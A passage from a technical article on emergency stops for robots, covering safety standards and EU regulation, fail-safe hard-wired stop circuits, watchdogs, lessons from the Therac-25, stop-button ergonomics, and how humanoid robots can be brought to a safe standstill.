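The standard requires independence in such a structure. Its checklist of measures against common-cause failure includes physical separation, different technologies and protection from interference, and the design has to score at least 65 points out of 100. Two recognisers on the robot's main computer would score poorly on separation. A design that scores below 65 in total can't achieve the grade, however many successful trials the recognisers have had.

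### Standards written for robots

The current standard for industrial robots is the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, in which part 1 covers the robot itself and part 2 covers the complete installation. The previous edition, from 2011, generally required performance level d with two channels for a robot's safety functions. That is one grade above level c, the minimum for emergency stops in ISO 13850. A designer connecting a speech recogniser to an industrial arm should therefore check which level the new edition requires for that function and class of robot, rather than assume that c is enough.

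The 2014 standard ISO 13482 applies to personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that carry people, and robots that people wear. A revision was moving into final approval in May 2026, according to *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum interview with Jae-Seong Lee of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. ISO is drafting a separate standard for robots that have to keep their balance.

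Lee argues that ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions but contains no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. He also argues that older adults, the intended users of many care robots, have no systematic role in the groups that write the standard. He does not discuss speech, but a spoken stop command is a good example of the problem because whether it works depends on the speaker's voice, fear and distance from the robot as well as on the machine. If the revised standard has no test for such cases, one manufacturer could test its speech recogniser with frail voices and another with its own engineers, and both could claim to follow the standard.

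### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive with almost the same rule on emergency stops remains in force. The regulation requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop device with clearly visible and quickly accessible controls. Its requirements on availability, latching and restarting closely match those in ISO 13850. The rule exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

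A spoken command can't satisfy this rule alone because nobody can see it. The regulation mentions speech in its section on ergonomics, which says that machines with self-evolving behaviour should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately, "such as verbally through words". A robot could fully follow that advice without having an emergency stop.

The rules for control systems affect a spoken stop more than the emergency-stop rule does. Neither a fault in the hardware or logic nor the loss of a network connection may lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that keeps pressing on someone because its main computer has frozen breaks the rule on faults, whether or not anyone has told it to stop. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A dance routine that ignores commands until it ends seems to conflict with this requirement.

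It is less clear whether a spoken command is "given" when the person says the word or when the recogniser accepts it. Under the first reading, every missed command breaks the rule. The second reading fits a section on control systems better, but a robot that fails to recognise the word would then break no rule about stopping, so the rule does little to make recognition reliable.

Under the regulation, a machine may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, except for certain restarts in automatic mode that create no hazard. The arm at Chulalongkorn University, which resumes when a person says "okay", would be hard to defend under this rule as a product. As a laboratory prototype it might be exempt, since the regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use.

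The regulation replaces its general stopping rules with different ones for driving, as opposed to moving an arm. Where safety requires it, a self-propelled machine needs an emergency device with a "fully independent" control in case the main means of stopping fails. A spoken command processed by the main computer does not qualify. A remote-controlled machine must also stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. If the humanoid in Beijing did continue its last movement after losing its remote, it would have broken this rule had it been on sale in the EU. Exhibitors at trade fairs may show machines that don't comply, as long as they disclose this on a sign and protect people during demonstrations.

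The regulation excludes domestic appliances covered by the EU's Low Voltage Directive, so some household robots may fall outside it. This exclusion may not apply to robots that run on low-voltage batteries. A maker has to determine whether its robot is excluded before deciding which of these duties apply.

If a maker calls a spoken stop a safety function, an outside body may also have to assess it. The regulation requires this assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. It does not define "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a recogniser whose training ended before sale is not covered. A maker who presents the spoken stop as a convenience avoids the question, and has good reason to do so if the robot also has a proper emergency stop.

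### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to permitting speech. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A spoken command could be such a procedure, because the article doesn't require anyone to press anything. But the robot would still have to reach a safe state, which it wouldn't do if it acknowledged the command and then dropped a person it was carrying.

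This duty does not yet apply, and most robots will become subject to it through a different legal route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

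The same law also removed machinery from the group of products to which the full high-risk rules apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and the additions should apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 is among the requirements to be carried over. Its wording allows a "similar procedure", but the Machinery Regulation also requires visible emergency stop devices, so a maker who wants to rely on speech for human oversight will still need the button.

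### Whether anyone has certified a spoken stop

One web search in English and one in German found no voice-operated stop certified as a safety function. Neither covered the certifiers' databases, so a certified product may exist.

The closest proposal is a voice-control system for factory machines from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology. Price (2023), in *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment*, suggests that an operator could shut down a machine by yelling "help!", but presents this as an addition to emergency stop buttons and reports no safety grade for it. The institute said the system was ready for sale and had been tested in several factories, which is evidence that it can work in noise but not that it fails rarely enough.

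Using sound does not by itself prevent a device from being certified. Sonair, where Fismen works, makes an ultrasonic sensor that locates obstacles, and in June 2025 she expected it to be certified at performance level d by the end of that year. The sensor had an advantage over a speech recogniser because IEC 61496 already sets requirements for devices that detect people without touching them, while there seems to be no equivalent standard for devices that detect spoken words.

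A buyer who sees a "voice emergency stop" advertised should ask for the certificate and check that it lists the spoken stop function, its performance level and the test conditions. A certificate for the robot's red stop button, or for the chip that runs the speech recogniser, does not cover the spoken stop function.

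## Build an emergency stop that does not depend on the robot's computer

A hard-wired emergency stop connects a button to the motors through switches and wires, bypassing the robot's main computer. If that computer freezes while the arm is pressing on someone's ribs, the button still works. Buttons, wires and relays can also fail, so the designer needs to know what the robot will do when each part breaks.

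### From the button to the motor

Pressing the red button opens two electrical contacts behind it. Both are "normally closed", which ABB's *Training Guide No. 2* defines as meaning that the circuit is closed until someone operates the switch. Current flows through the contacts whenever the robot is allowed to move, and pressing the button interrupts it. The button has to work by direct mechanical action, according to Machine Design's *Designing E-Stop Switches*, so that a hard push can separate contacts that have stuck together. But the contacts stay closed when the button is pressed if the block that holds them has fallen off the back. Some makers guard against this with an extra contact that opens when the block comes loose.

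Wear is a smaller worry. EAO's *Emergency Stops What Designers Need to Know* gives the required mechanical life as 6,050 operations. An owner who tested the button once a month would take about 500 years to reach that number. The worked safety calculation in IDEC's *Order of actions and safety principles* leaves out mechanical failure of the button, provided the number of operations stays within a limit.

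Each contact has its own pair of wires, which gives the circuit two channels. If a wire breaks, the current stops and so does the robot. A short circuit is more dangerous. If a cart crushes the cable and presses two wires together, current can bypass the open contact. Pressing the button then has no effect on that channel, but the other channel still stops the robot.

Both channels lead to a monitoring relay. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed, and this unit contains two in series, one for each channel, so either can cut the current alone. Relay contacts sometimes weld together after repeated use. The unit detects this through a rigid link between each power contact and a monitoring contact. If the power contact welds, the monitoring contact can't close, and the unit blocks the next restart. The stop fails only if both relays weld before anyone repairs the first. Eaton,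 which sells such relays, says their outputs switch off when someone operates the safety device or when a fault occurs.

From here the circuit can stop the motors in either of two ways. One uses contactors, heavy-duty relays that disconnect the electricity supply. Their contacts can also weld shut, so designers put two contactors in series and run a feedback wire to the monitoring relay, which permits a restart only if both have opened.

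The other route is the safe-torque-off input on the motor drive. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works in a common type of industrial drive. The drive turns the motor with a rotating magnetic field, which it produces by opening and closing six electronic switches in a precise pattern. A microprocessor generates the pattern and sends it to the switches through optocouplers, components that pass a signal across a gap as light. Safe torque off removes the optocouplers' supply voltage. Even if the microprocessor keeps generating patterns, correct or not, none reaches the switches, so the motor produces no torque.

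Drives of this type rarely fail in a way that keeps the motor turning. A short circuit in one of the six switches usually blows a fuse or destroys other switches, and electrical interference can't by chance produce the switching pattern that turns the motor. With the torque off, certain pairs of simultaneous faults can still jerk the motor by up to half a turn. Through a 100-to-1 gearbox, half a turn moves a robot's joint by 1.8 degrees, or about 3 centimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. The designer has to check whether that movement could hurt someone.

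The shut-off circuit can also be designed to work despite a single fault. The drive maker can divide the six switches into an upper and a lower group and give each group its own shut-off. The motor cannot turn without both groups, so blocking either one is enough to shut it off. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes an arrangement in which the monitoring relay switches off a two-pole 24-volt signal to the drive, and two internal channels then block the pulses.

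Many drives also have an input called "controller enable". Removing its signal stops the motor, but only if the drive's microprocessor acts on the change. Werner and colleagues rate this single channel at performance level b at most, one level below the minimum for an emergency stop.

Once the torque is off, a moving joint coasts and a raised arm may fall. Robot arms therefore commonly have brakes that springs close and an electromagnet holds open, so they close when power is lost. A worn or oily lining can let the joint slip even when the brake is closed, and wiring checks cannot detect this. The robot can test for it by periodically pushing against the closed brake and measuring whether the joint slips. Where a failed brake could drop a load, Werner and colleagues suggest a supplementary mechanical brake.

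If the robot brakes under motor power before the torque is cut, the designer has to allow for a fault during braking. The simplest design starts a timer when someone presses the button and cuts the torque when the time runs out. Nothing checks the braking while the timer runs, so a faulty drive could let the motor run on or even speed it up. With a half-second timer, an arm that kept moving at 1 metre per second would travel 50 centimetres before the torque was cut. A drive that monitors the deceleration can cut the torque as soon as the joint fails to slow. Werner and colleagues call this monitoring essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons and could break loose.

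Finally, the button has to stay in when the person lets go. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, depending on the settings, a drive may restart automatically as soon as the signal at its safety input returns. If the button sprang back, the arm could start pushing again when the person took their hand away. A button that latched without opening its contacts would look pressed while the robot was still live. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* says that it must be impossible to engage the device without triggering a stop. Machine Design points out that if people have pressed several buttons, someone must release every one of them before the robot can restart. The reset button can also stick down, so monitoring relays often accept a reset only after the operator has pressed the button and let go.

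A fault in one channel of a duplicated circuit can go unnoticed until someone needs the stop, because the other channel still works. Werner and colleagues accept at most a year between tests at performance level d for duplicated parts of a drive that can't be tested without interrupting work. At level e, they accept at most three months, or one day for the strictest circuit structure. The machine has to prompt for the test and prevent further operation if it is overdue. A household robot could ask its owner once a month to press the button, and it could stay still until they did.

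### Why a broken wire should stop the robot

The button circuit uses fail-safe wiring, so losing the signal stops the robot. With an ordinary spoken stop, the robot keeps moving until a signal arrives. Every part therefore has to work, and nobody discovers a failed part until someone shouts the command.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A stop has ten parts, each with a 1% chance of failing during the year, and nobody tests it. If the stop works only when all ten parts do, the chance that it has failed by the end of the year is

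1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Now suppose nine of the ten parts stop the robot when they fail. The owner discovers those faults at once and has them repaired, so only the tenth part can fail unnoticed. The chance that the emergency stop doesn't work falls to 1%, but the chance of at least one needless halt during the year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%.

The same calculation applies whether the person presses a button or speaks. A stop button in a phone app has the same weakness as a spoken stop, as does a button with a normally open contact, which sends a signal only when pressed. The table compares four designs, and its entries follow from how the parts connect.

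| Fault | Normally closed button | Normally open button | Spoken stop on the main computer | Separate keyword spotter with fail-safe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks | Robot stops | Stop lost, unnoticed | Stop lost, unnoticed | Robot stops if it is the output wire; stop lost if it is the microphone's |
| The stop circuit loses power, or the speech program crashes | Robot stops | Stop lost, unnoticed | Stop lost, unnoticed | Robot stops |
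| The main computer freezes | Stop still works | Stop still works | Stop lost | Stop still works |
| Every part works, but the command has no effect | Only after an incomplete push | Only after an incomplete push | Noise, accent or a misheard word | Noise, accent or a misheard word |

For someone beside the robot with a free hand, the choice between the first two columns can matter more than the choice between a button and a spoken command. Replacing a spoken command with a normally open button removes recognition errors and the dependence on the main computer, but a broken wire can still disable the stop for months.

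Fail-safe wiring can't help when a working keyword spotter misses the word "stop", because the spotter's output is the same as when nobody has said it. For a voice control to be fail-safe, the user would have to keep repeating "go", and the robot would halt when the repetition ceased. People wouldn't put up with that for long, although they do accept hand controls that must be held down to keep a machine running.

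### Stopping when a signal ceases

An enabling switch lets the robot move only while a person keeps it pressed. Engineers use it when they must work near a robot with its guards open. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, says that hazardous movements in such cases run at limited speed or torque, and often only while someone presses an enabling switch. The usual version has three positions. The robot can move when the switch is in the middle position and stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

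The switch's main weakness is that it depends on the person holding it. It doesn't protect a bystander the holder can't see. Hands get tired, and people tape switches down. The switch also makes little sense for a robot meant to clean while its owner is out. It would suit a carer using a robot to lift someone, or a technician demonstrating a humanoid to a crowd, since both should be watching the robot throughout.

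A dead man's switch works on the same principle but stops the machine if the operator collapses or falls away from the controls. On walk-behind mowers sold in the United States since 1982, the blades must stop within three seconds after the user releases the control. The switch fails if something else keeps it pressed. In the Waterfall train disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a heart attack and his slumped body held the pedal down. A robot that pins its operator against the handset could also keep the switch pressed. Trains now often have a vigilance system, which applies the brakes unless the driver releases the control and presses it again when a buzzer sounds. Some boats have a cord that should stop the engine if the driver falls overboard, but some owners defeat it by tying it to the boat.

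A watchdog applies the idea to the computer. The motion program sends a signal to a separate timer, say every 10 milliseconds, and if no signal arrives within the set time, the timer should open the robot's safety circuit. Many computer watchdogs restart the computer instead, which leaves the drives without instructions while it loads and could set the robot moving again afterwards. The timer also needs its own clock, because if it shares the computer's clock, it stops when that clock fails.

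A watchdog detects a frozen computer, one of the faults that disable a spoken stop, without anyone having to notice the danger or reach a button. It doesn't detect a program that is running but wrong, such as one that drives the robot at a glass door while sending every signal on time. It may even miss a frozen motion program if the programmer has put the signal in a small background routine that keeps running after the rest has stopped. The program should therefore be able to send the signal only after it has read the encoders, calculated the next movement and sent it to the drives. For a runaway joint, the designer needs a separate monitor that measures the joint's speed and cuts the torque when the speed exceeds a limit. Werner and colleagues describe drives in which two processors each measure the movement, compare their data and have their own means of shutting off the motor.

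The chip running the separate keyword spotter can crash with its output switched on, and the robot would then keep moving without a working spoken stop. A crash is much more likely to stop the robot if the safety circuit allows movement only while it receives a pulsing signal, with each pulse generated by the spotter's program.

A wireless emergency stop lets a person carry the button. In the safer design, the transmitter sends radio messages continuously, and the robot halts when they stop, whether because someone pressed the button, the battery ran out or the person walked out of range. The receiver has to open the safety circuit itself. If it passes the command to the main computer instead, a frozen computer disables the wireless stop as well.

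Radio links lose messages, so the designer has to choose how many in a row may go missing before the robot halts. Suppose the handset sends a message every 50 milliseconds and the robot stops after four consecutive losses. If the link loses 1% of messages at random, the robot makes a false stop about once in 1,400 hours, but at 10% it makes more than six an hour. Waiting for eight missing messages would reduce the rate at 10% loss to about one in 1,500 hours, but the robot could then keep moving for 400 milliseconds after the signal stopped, which is 40 centimetres at 1 metre per second. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when someone stands between the handset and the robot, so false stops would be more frequent than calculated here.

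False stops affect safety as well as convenience, because people look for ways around a device that keeps interrupting them. Similarly, according to Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design*, if the emergency stop is the only way to stop a machine, operators who see it as an obstacle to their work will try to defeat it. A robot should therefore also have an ordinary pause command, which can be spoken.

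### What Therac-25 lost with its hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous configuration. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for protection.

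The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiation therapy machines both contained the software error implicated in the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that hardware interlocks limited the consequences on the Therac-20. Testing had given little warning. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official explained that some of the accidents happened only if an operator did something within a very short time, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. A robot that has obeyed a thousand spoken stop commands may likewise have a fault that appears only under rare conditions.

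AECL's remedies included a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse. The circuit could respond to an overdose without identifying whether a software error or a broken component had caused it, just as a stop button works without a diagnosis. AECL also inspected the software that controlled two of the machine's functions and found no errors, but *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* quotes its admission that the inspection could not give "a high level of confidence in their reliability". AECL therefore added computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

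The comparison with the Therac-20 is good evidence that robot designers should keep protection that works when the software is wrong. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. The advice has been hard to follow. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

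The Therac-25 case is weaker evidence for an emergency stop button than for interlocks, because an interlock acts by itself, while a button needs a person who has noticed the danger. The Therac-25's radiation sensors became overloaded and indicated a low dose, so the operators had no reason to press a button. On a robot, the closest equivalents to the missing interlocks are hardware limits on speed and force. The two machines may also have differed in other ways that affected the number of injuries, so the comparison can't show how many injuries the interlocks prevented.

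Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software alone. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could find nothing wrong with it. The company changed the design and claimed that the machine was now 100,000 times safer, but patients continued to receive overdoses. Hardware also needs checking. When AECL described its new interlock circuit to the FDA, it swapped the "high" and "low" signals. That mistake was in the documents, but the same swap in the wiring of a fail-safe circuit would let the machine run when it should stop.

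### How people use the button

The size and position of a stop button affect how quickly people can press it, but only by hundredths of a second if they are already holding the control it is on. Collins tested this at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, 1989). Teach pendants are handheld controls for programming industrial robots, and at the time each maker chose whether to put the stop button on the front, top or side.

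In Collins's experiment, twelve men aged 21 to 30 each held down a touch pad on a model pendant while watching an industrial robot repeat a task. When the robot made an erratic movement, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button. Collins tested the button in ten positions and two diameters, 1.3 and 2.5 centimetres. Each man tried every combination three times, making 60 stops in all. The timer measured only how long his hand took to move from the pad to the button, not how long he took to notice the fault.

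The large button on the front was quickest, at 0.110 seconds on average in the best position. The small button on the left side was slowest, at 0.169 seconds. Over all positions, the large button took about 7% less time than the small one. Reaching round to the side or top meant changing direction partway. Collins recommended putting the emergency stop on the same surface as the other keys and making it larger than half an inch.

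The best button was 0.059 seconds faster than the worst, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 6 centimetres in that time. That could be enough to save someone's fingers, but it is small compared with the third to half of a second that people in Helander and Sugimoto's experiments needed to notice a wrong movement and press a button. The men tested had also practised 20 stops, knew that the robot would misbehave and stood behind a plywood barrier. A frightened person whose button is across the kitchen would lose much more time than a better-shaped button could save.

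A larger drawback of guards is that they make buttons harder to press. In a 1986 ergonomic experiment with common machine buttons, people operated an unguarded button faster and with fewer failures than a guarded one. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches (7.6 centimetres) wide also did better than an unguarded 7/8-inch (2.2-centimetre) one. Yet EAO notes that standards for semiconductor factories require palm guards on emergency stops, presumably because an accidental stop there is expensive. Setting a speech recogniser's threshold involves the same trade-off between accidental and missed stops. In a home, where a needless halt usually does little harm, the button should normally have no guard.

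*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) contains a rare record of someone using an emergency stop as a robot arm neared a person. It describes workshops in a dance studio where disabled dancers improvised with two Franka robot arms. One team member watched each arm with a hand near its emergency stop button. In February 2024, the team was testing a recorded movement while a dancer leaned back on cushions with her prostheses off. They had mistakenly played a recording from one arm on the other, which had different furniture around it.

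In the video, the people in the room were slow to become certain that something was wrong. At 12 seconds the watcher began following the end of the arm closely. At 20 seconds the dancer drew in her arms and glanced at the watcher, while the person at the computer made a worried noise and stood up. At 27 seconds the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. Two seconds later, when it was close to her left thigh, the watcher pressed the button and the arm froze with a loud clunk.

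The assigned watcher was probably the most useful precaution. The dancer was relaxing and had no button of her own, and the safety cushions the team had put behind her may have made it harder to get away. A spoken stop might also have worked, since the robot's computer had not failed and was only playing the wrong recording. But Benford and colleagues report that for about ten seconds people showed alarm through glances, movements and noises, without speaking. A shout would have helped only if someone had been ready to give it, as the watcher was ready to press the button.

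Even she had doubts about the button, and recalled thinking, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly". The researchers suggest practising beforehand to learn how the button feels. In another improvisation that day, an arm made slight contact with a dancer's back. The person at the button looked distressed but did not press it because they had decided that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. Watchers should know before they start that they may stop the robot when in doubt, and that nobody will blame them for spoiling the performance.

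### When a working button is no help

Someone held against the front of a robot can't reach a single button on its back, and trying to may put their hand among the moving joints. With the robot powered off, the designer should have a real person try to reach the button from each position in the fault list: pinned against a wall, lying on the floor and seated in a wheelchair. A second button, a cord around the robot's body or a wireless stop can cover the positions where the first button is out of reach.

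A visitor may not recognise the emergency stop button. To make a household robot look friendly, its maker may be tempted to use a small white button that matches the body, or one that also switches the robot on. Leuze, a German sensor maker, summarises the standards as requiring a device that people recognise without thinking, which is why emergency stops are red and yellow. An unexplained red button can still confuse people in a room with several machines.

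If each robot has its own stop button, someone may stop the wrong machine. In the dance studio, each arm had its own button, and the second arm kept moving after the watcher had stopped the first. That did no harm because the other pair were at a distance and had their own watcher. But if two robots are carrying a table together, stopping one may make the other drag it. NIST's guide says that where machines work together, the emergency stop must also halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept moving. Wireless buttons can look alike and may pair with a robot in the next room, so each should carry the name or colour of its robot, and the owner should test it after every pairing.

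If the robot halts whenever it loses the remote's signal, a dead battery only interrupts its work. A dead battery is dangerous in a cheaper remote that sends a signal only when someone presses the button, because the owner may not discover the problem until the robot fails to stop. A buyer can find out which design they have by removing the remote's battery while the robot is moving slowly in an empty room.

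Some people can't press a button because their hands are weak or paralysed, as with some of the intended users of the Obi feeding robot, or because both arms are trapped. A spoken stop is valuable to them, but a switch worked by the head, a foot or a puff of breath can also open the same fail-safe circuit as the red button. A second person sitting within reach of the button can press it for them.

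## Decide what state the stopped robot should be in

Even if an emergency stop works every time, the designer must choose what the robot does after someone presses the button. The robot could go limp, lock its joints, stand and balance, or kneel before it switches off. On a two-legged robot, the wrong choice can do more harm than the original fault.

### The three stop categories

The three stop categories that Universal Robots uses come from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A factory arm makes a category 0 stop when its emergency stop cuts the power immediately and the brakes clamp the joints. A category 1 stop brakes the robot before cutting the power, which suits an arm carrying a heavy casting that might fly out of the gripper if the brakes closed at full speed. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so an arm can pause with its screwdriver in a screw while someone reaches past it.

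*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes a variant of category 1 in which the arm must stay on its planned path while it brakes, so that it doesn't swing into something beside the path. The study also found that the stops on three commercial arms did not exactly match the standard's categories, and that an outside device could trigger only some of them. Anyone wiring an extra button to a commercial arm should check which kind of stop the button will trigger.

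ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, but not 2. Both permitted categories end with the motors unpowered, which is a problem for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

### What can happen when the power goes off

A two-legged robot can fall over. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, writing for a study group at the engineering association IEEE, ranks stability as the first safety concern with humanoids. The Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review describes a fall at a trade fair in March 2025. Digit, a warehouse humanoid made by the US company Agility Robotics, seemed to be moving boxes normally until it collapsed face first onto the concrete and dropped the container it was carrying. Digit is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 65 kilograms.

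The energy a fall releases is the robot's mass times the acceleration of gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops:

*E* = *m* × *g* × *h*

A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules. Digit would release about 510 joules over the same drop, and a 35 kg robot whose centre of mass dropped half a metre would release about 170. A 5 kg forearm swinging at 1 metre per second carries 2.5 joules. Cutting the power to stop that swing could therefore cause the 60 kg robot to fall with nearly 200 times the energy. This comparison overstates the danger to a bystander, because the floor and the robot absorb much of the fall's energy. It also leaves out crushing, since an arm under power can keep pressing long after the first contact.

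A robot that falls with its joints locked may land harder than a limp one, which usually buckles at the knees and lands more slowly. If a 1.8-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. The fall takes about 1.3 seconds from a lean of 5 degrees, so a person standing in front of the robot has little time to move.

Robots that can't fall over can still cause harm when they lose power. A gripper that needs current or air pressure to stay closed will drop whatever it is holding, such as a pan of boiling water. A spring or a self-locking gear prevents this by keeping the gripper closed, but it will also keep hold of someone's hand if the hand is caught in the gripper.

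An arm without brakes sags, and a person underneath may be unable to lift it. If 10 kg of the arm's weight rests on someone's throat, it presses with about 100 newtons. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that a blow to the throat with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15 kg bag (about 150 newtons) could cause serious injury. Brakes keep the arm from sagging, but they also hold it in place if it was already pressing on someone. A robot that works close to people therefore needs a way for someone to release its joints and gripper by hand after the stop.

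The right stop also depends on the robot's posture. Cutting power to the humanoid that was thrashing on its back in Beijing would not have made it fall, but doing so a minute earlier might have dropped it on a visitor.

### A controlled stop needs a working controller

The gentlest way to stop a working humanoid is usually to let it finish its step, stand still and perhaps kneel. That requires the software, sensors and motors that keep it upright, and in a malfunctioning robot one of these may have failed. A separate button with its own wires doesn't solve this if it only sends a stop request to the balance controller.

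Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call the problem the "fail-passive gap". Machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe. These Siemens engineers built a work area around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller that sent stop commands to the robot by radio. Engineers can use established methods to calculate failure rates for the sensing and decision parts of such a system. They can also do this for the two contactors that cut the power in an ordinary machine, which have about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. On the humanoid, balance software replaces the contactors, and nobody has established its failure rate.

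The engineers cut communication with the robot in four different ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. By the formula used earlier for speech trials, 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The balance controller was working in all 12 trials, so they show that the robot can stop safely when the radio link fails, but they didn't test whether it can do so when the controller fails.

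Even a working controller can't always stop the robot at once. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down in the right place before it can stand still, and braking too hard can knock it over. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the mechanical part of the stop and put the worst total, including the measured radio delay, at about 1.1 seconds. With the longest radio delay the system tolerates before it declares the link lost, the worst values add up to 1.27 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain would have to be at least 2 metres from the robot, in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres.

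In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid to decide whether it can still stop on its feet. One program brings the robot to a standstill. Two others run continuously, one estimating the probability that the stop would succeed and the other rating how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings, a tenth of a second. Otherwise its motors switch to damping, resisting movement so that the robot sinks instead of collapsing.

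In simulation, the stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second, but its success rate dropped a lot somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

The decision rule prevents most failed attempts to stay up, but it can increase the total number of falls, which the success rate doesn't show. In a separate simulated test of 16,161 stops, 797 would have ended in a fall if the robot had always tried to stay up. The strictest rule approved only 31 of those, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every robot that goes into damping ends up on the floor, the rule raises the number of falls from 797 to 2,288. That is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less harmful than a failed attempt to stand, which Long and colleagues did not measure.

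They also tested five movements on a real G1, 30 times each, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment. The robot failed in 5 of 90 attempts on the three easiest movements and 28 of 30 on the hardest. For the remaining movement, the paper gives two conflicting figures, one failure in 30 attempts and a 50% failure rate. The researchers had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the estimators' own output. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the estimators work.

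This method could prevent many falls when someone stops a healthy robot, but it is little help against a malfunction. A frozen computer disables the stopping program and both estimators, and damping needs working drives. Ding and colleagues point out that an earlier monitor of this kind doesn't by itself supply the failure rate that certification requires, because it learns from data.

### Ways to make the stop safe

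The designer can protect people from a balancing robot in at least five ways. Nobody seems to have tested them side by side, so the table relies on inference.

| Approach | Main computer frozen | One joint's drive running away | Main danger left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controller that balances or lowers the robot | Works if it has its own sensors and can command the drives | Probably fails | The robot falls |
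| Brakes that lock the joints | Works | Works if the motor also loses power | The robot tips over stiffly or keeps hold of someone |
| Controlled stop, then power removal after a fixed time | Works after the delay | Works after the delay | Movement during the delay, then a fall |
| Clear space around the robot | Works | Works | Someone enters the space |
| Body that rests stably without power | Works | Works once the power is off | Loads drop and arms sag |

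A separate controller is attractive because lowering a robot to the floor is simpler than walking, so engineers could write a smaller program and test it more thoroughly. The controller needs its own processor and balance sensor, or it will share faults with the main computer. In the Siemens trial, the robot's onboard computer was not rated for safety work.

A safety measure borrowed from fixed machines can create a new hazard on a humanoid, as it did with Digit. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company first gave the robot a remote emergency stop and then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, Digit fell. Halting a bolted-down arm whenever a signal disappears only delays its work, but the radio handset that made six false stops an hour in the earlier calculation could make a humanoid fall that often.

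Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. Velagapudi says the robot has a set time to reach a safe state and may drop its load and go down on all fours before the power goes off. Agility doesn't say whether the safety computer can lower Digit on its own or relies on the main controller. The company still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers when they could endanger people by moving or falling.

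The time limit makes this kind of stop useful in a malfunction. Suppose people stop a humanoid 100 times, the balance controller works in 90 of those stops, and a working controller lowers the robot successfully 96% of the time. Cutting the power at once would cause 100 falls. With a controlled stop and a two-second limit, about 86 stops end gently and about four end in a fall even though the controller works. In the other ten, the faulty robot can keep moving for up to two seconds before it falls. A separate timer has to enforce the limit. Two seconds may be too long if the robot is pressing on someone, so this design also needs the braking monitor described earlier.

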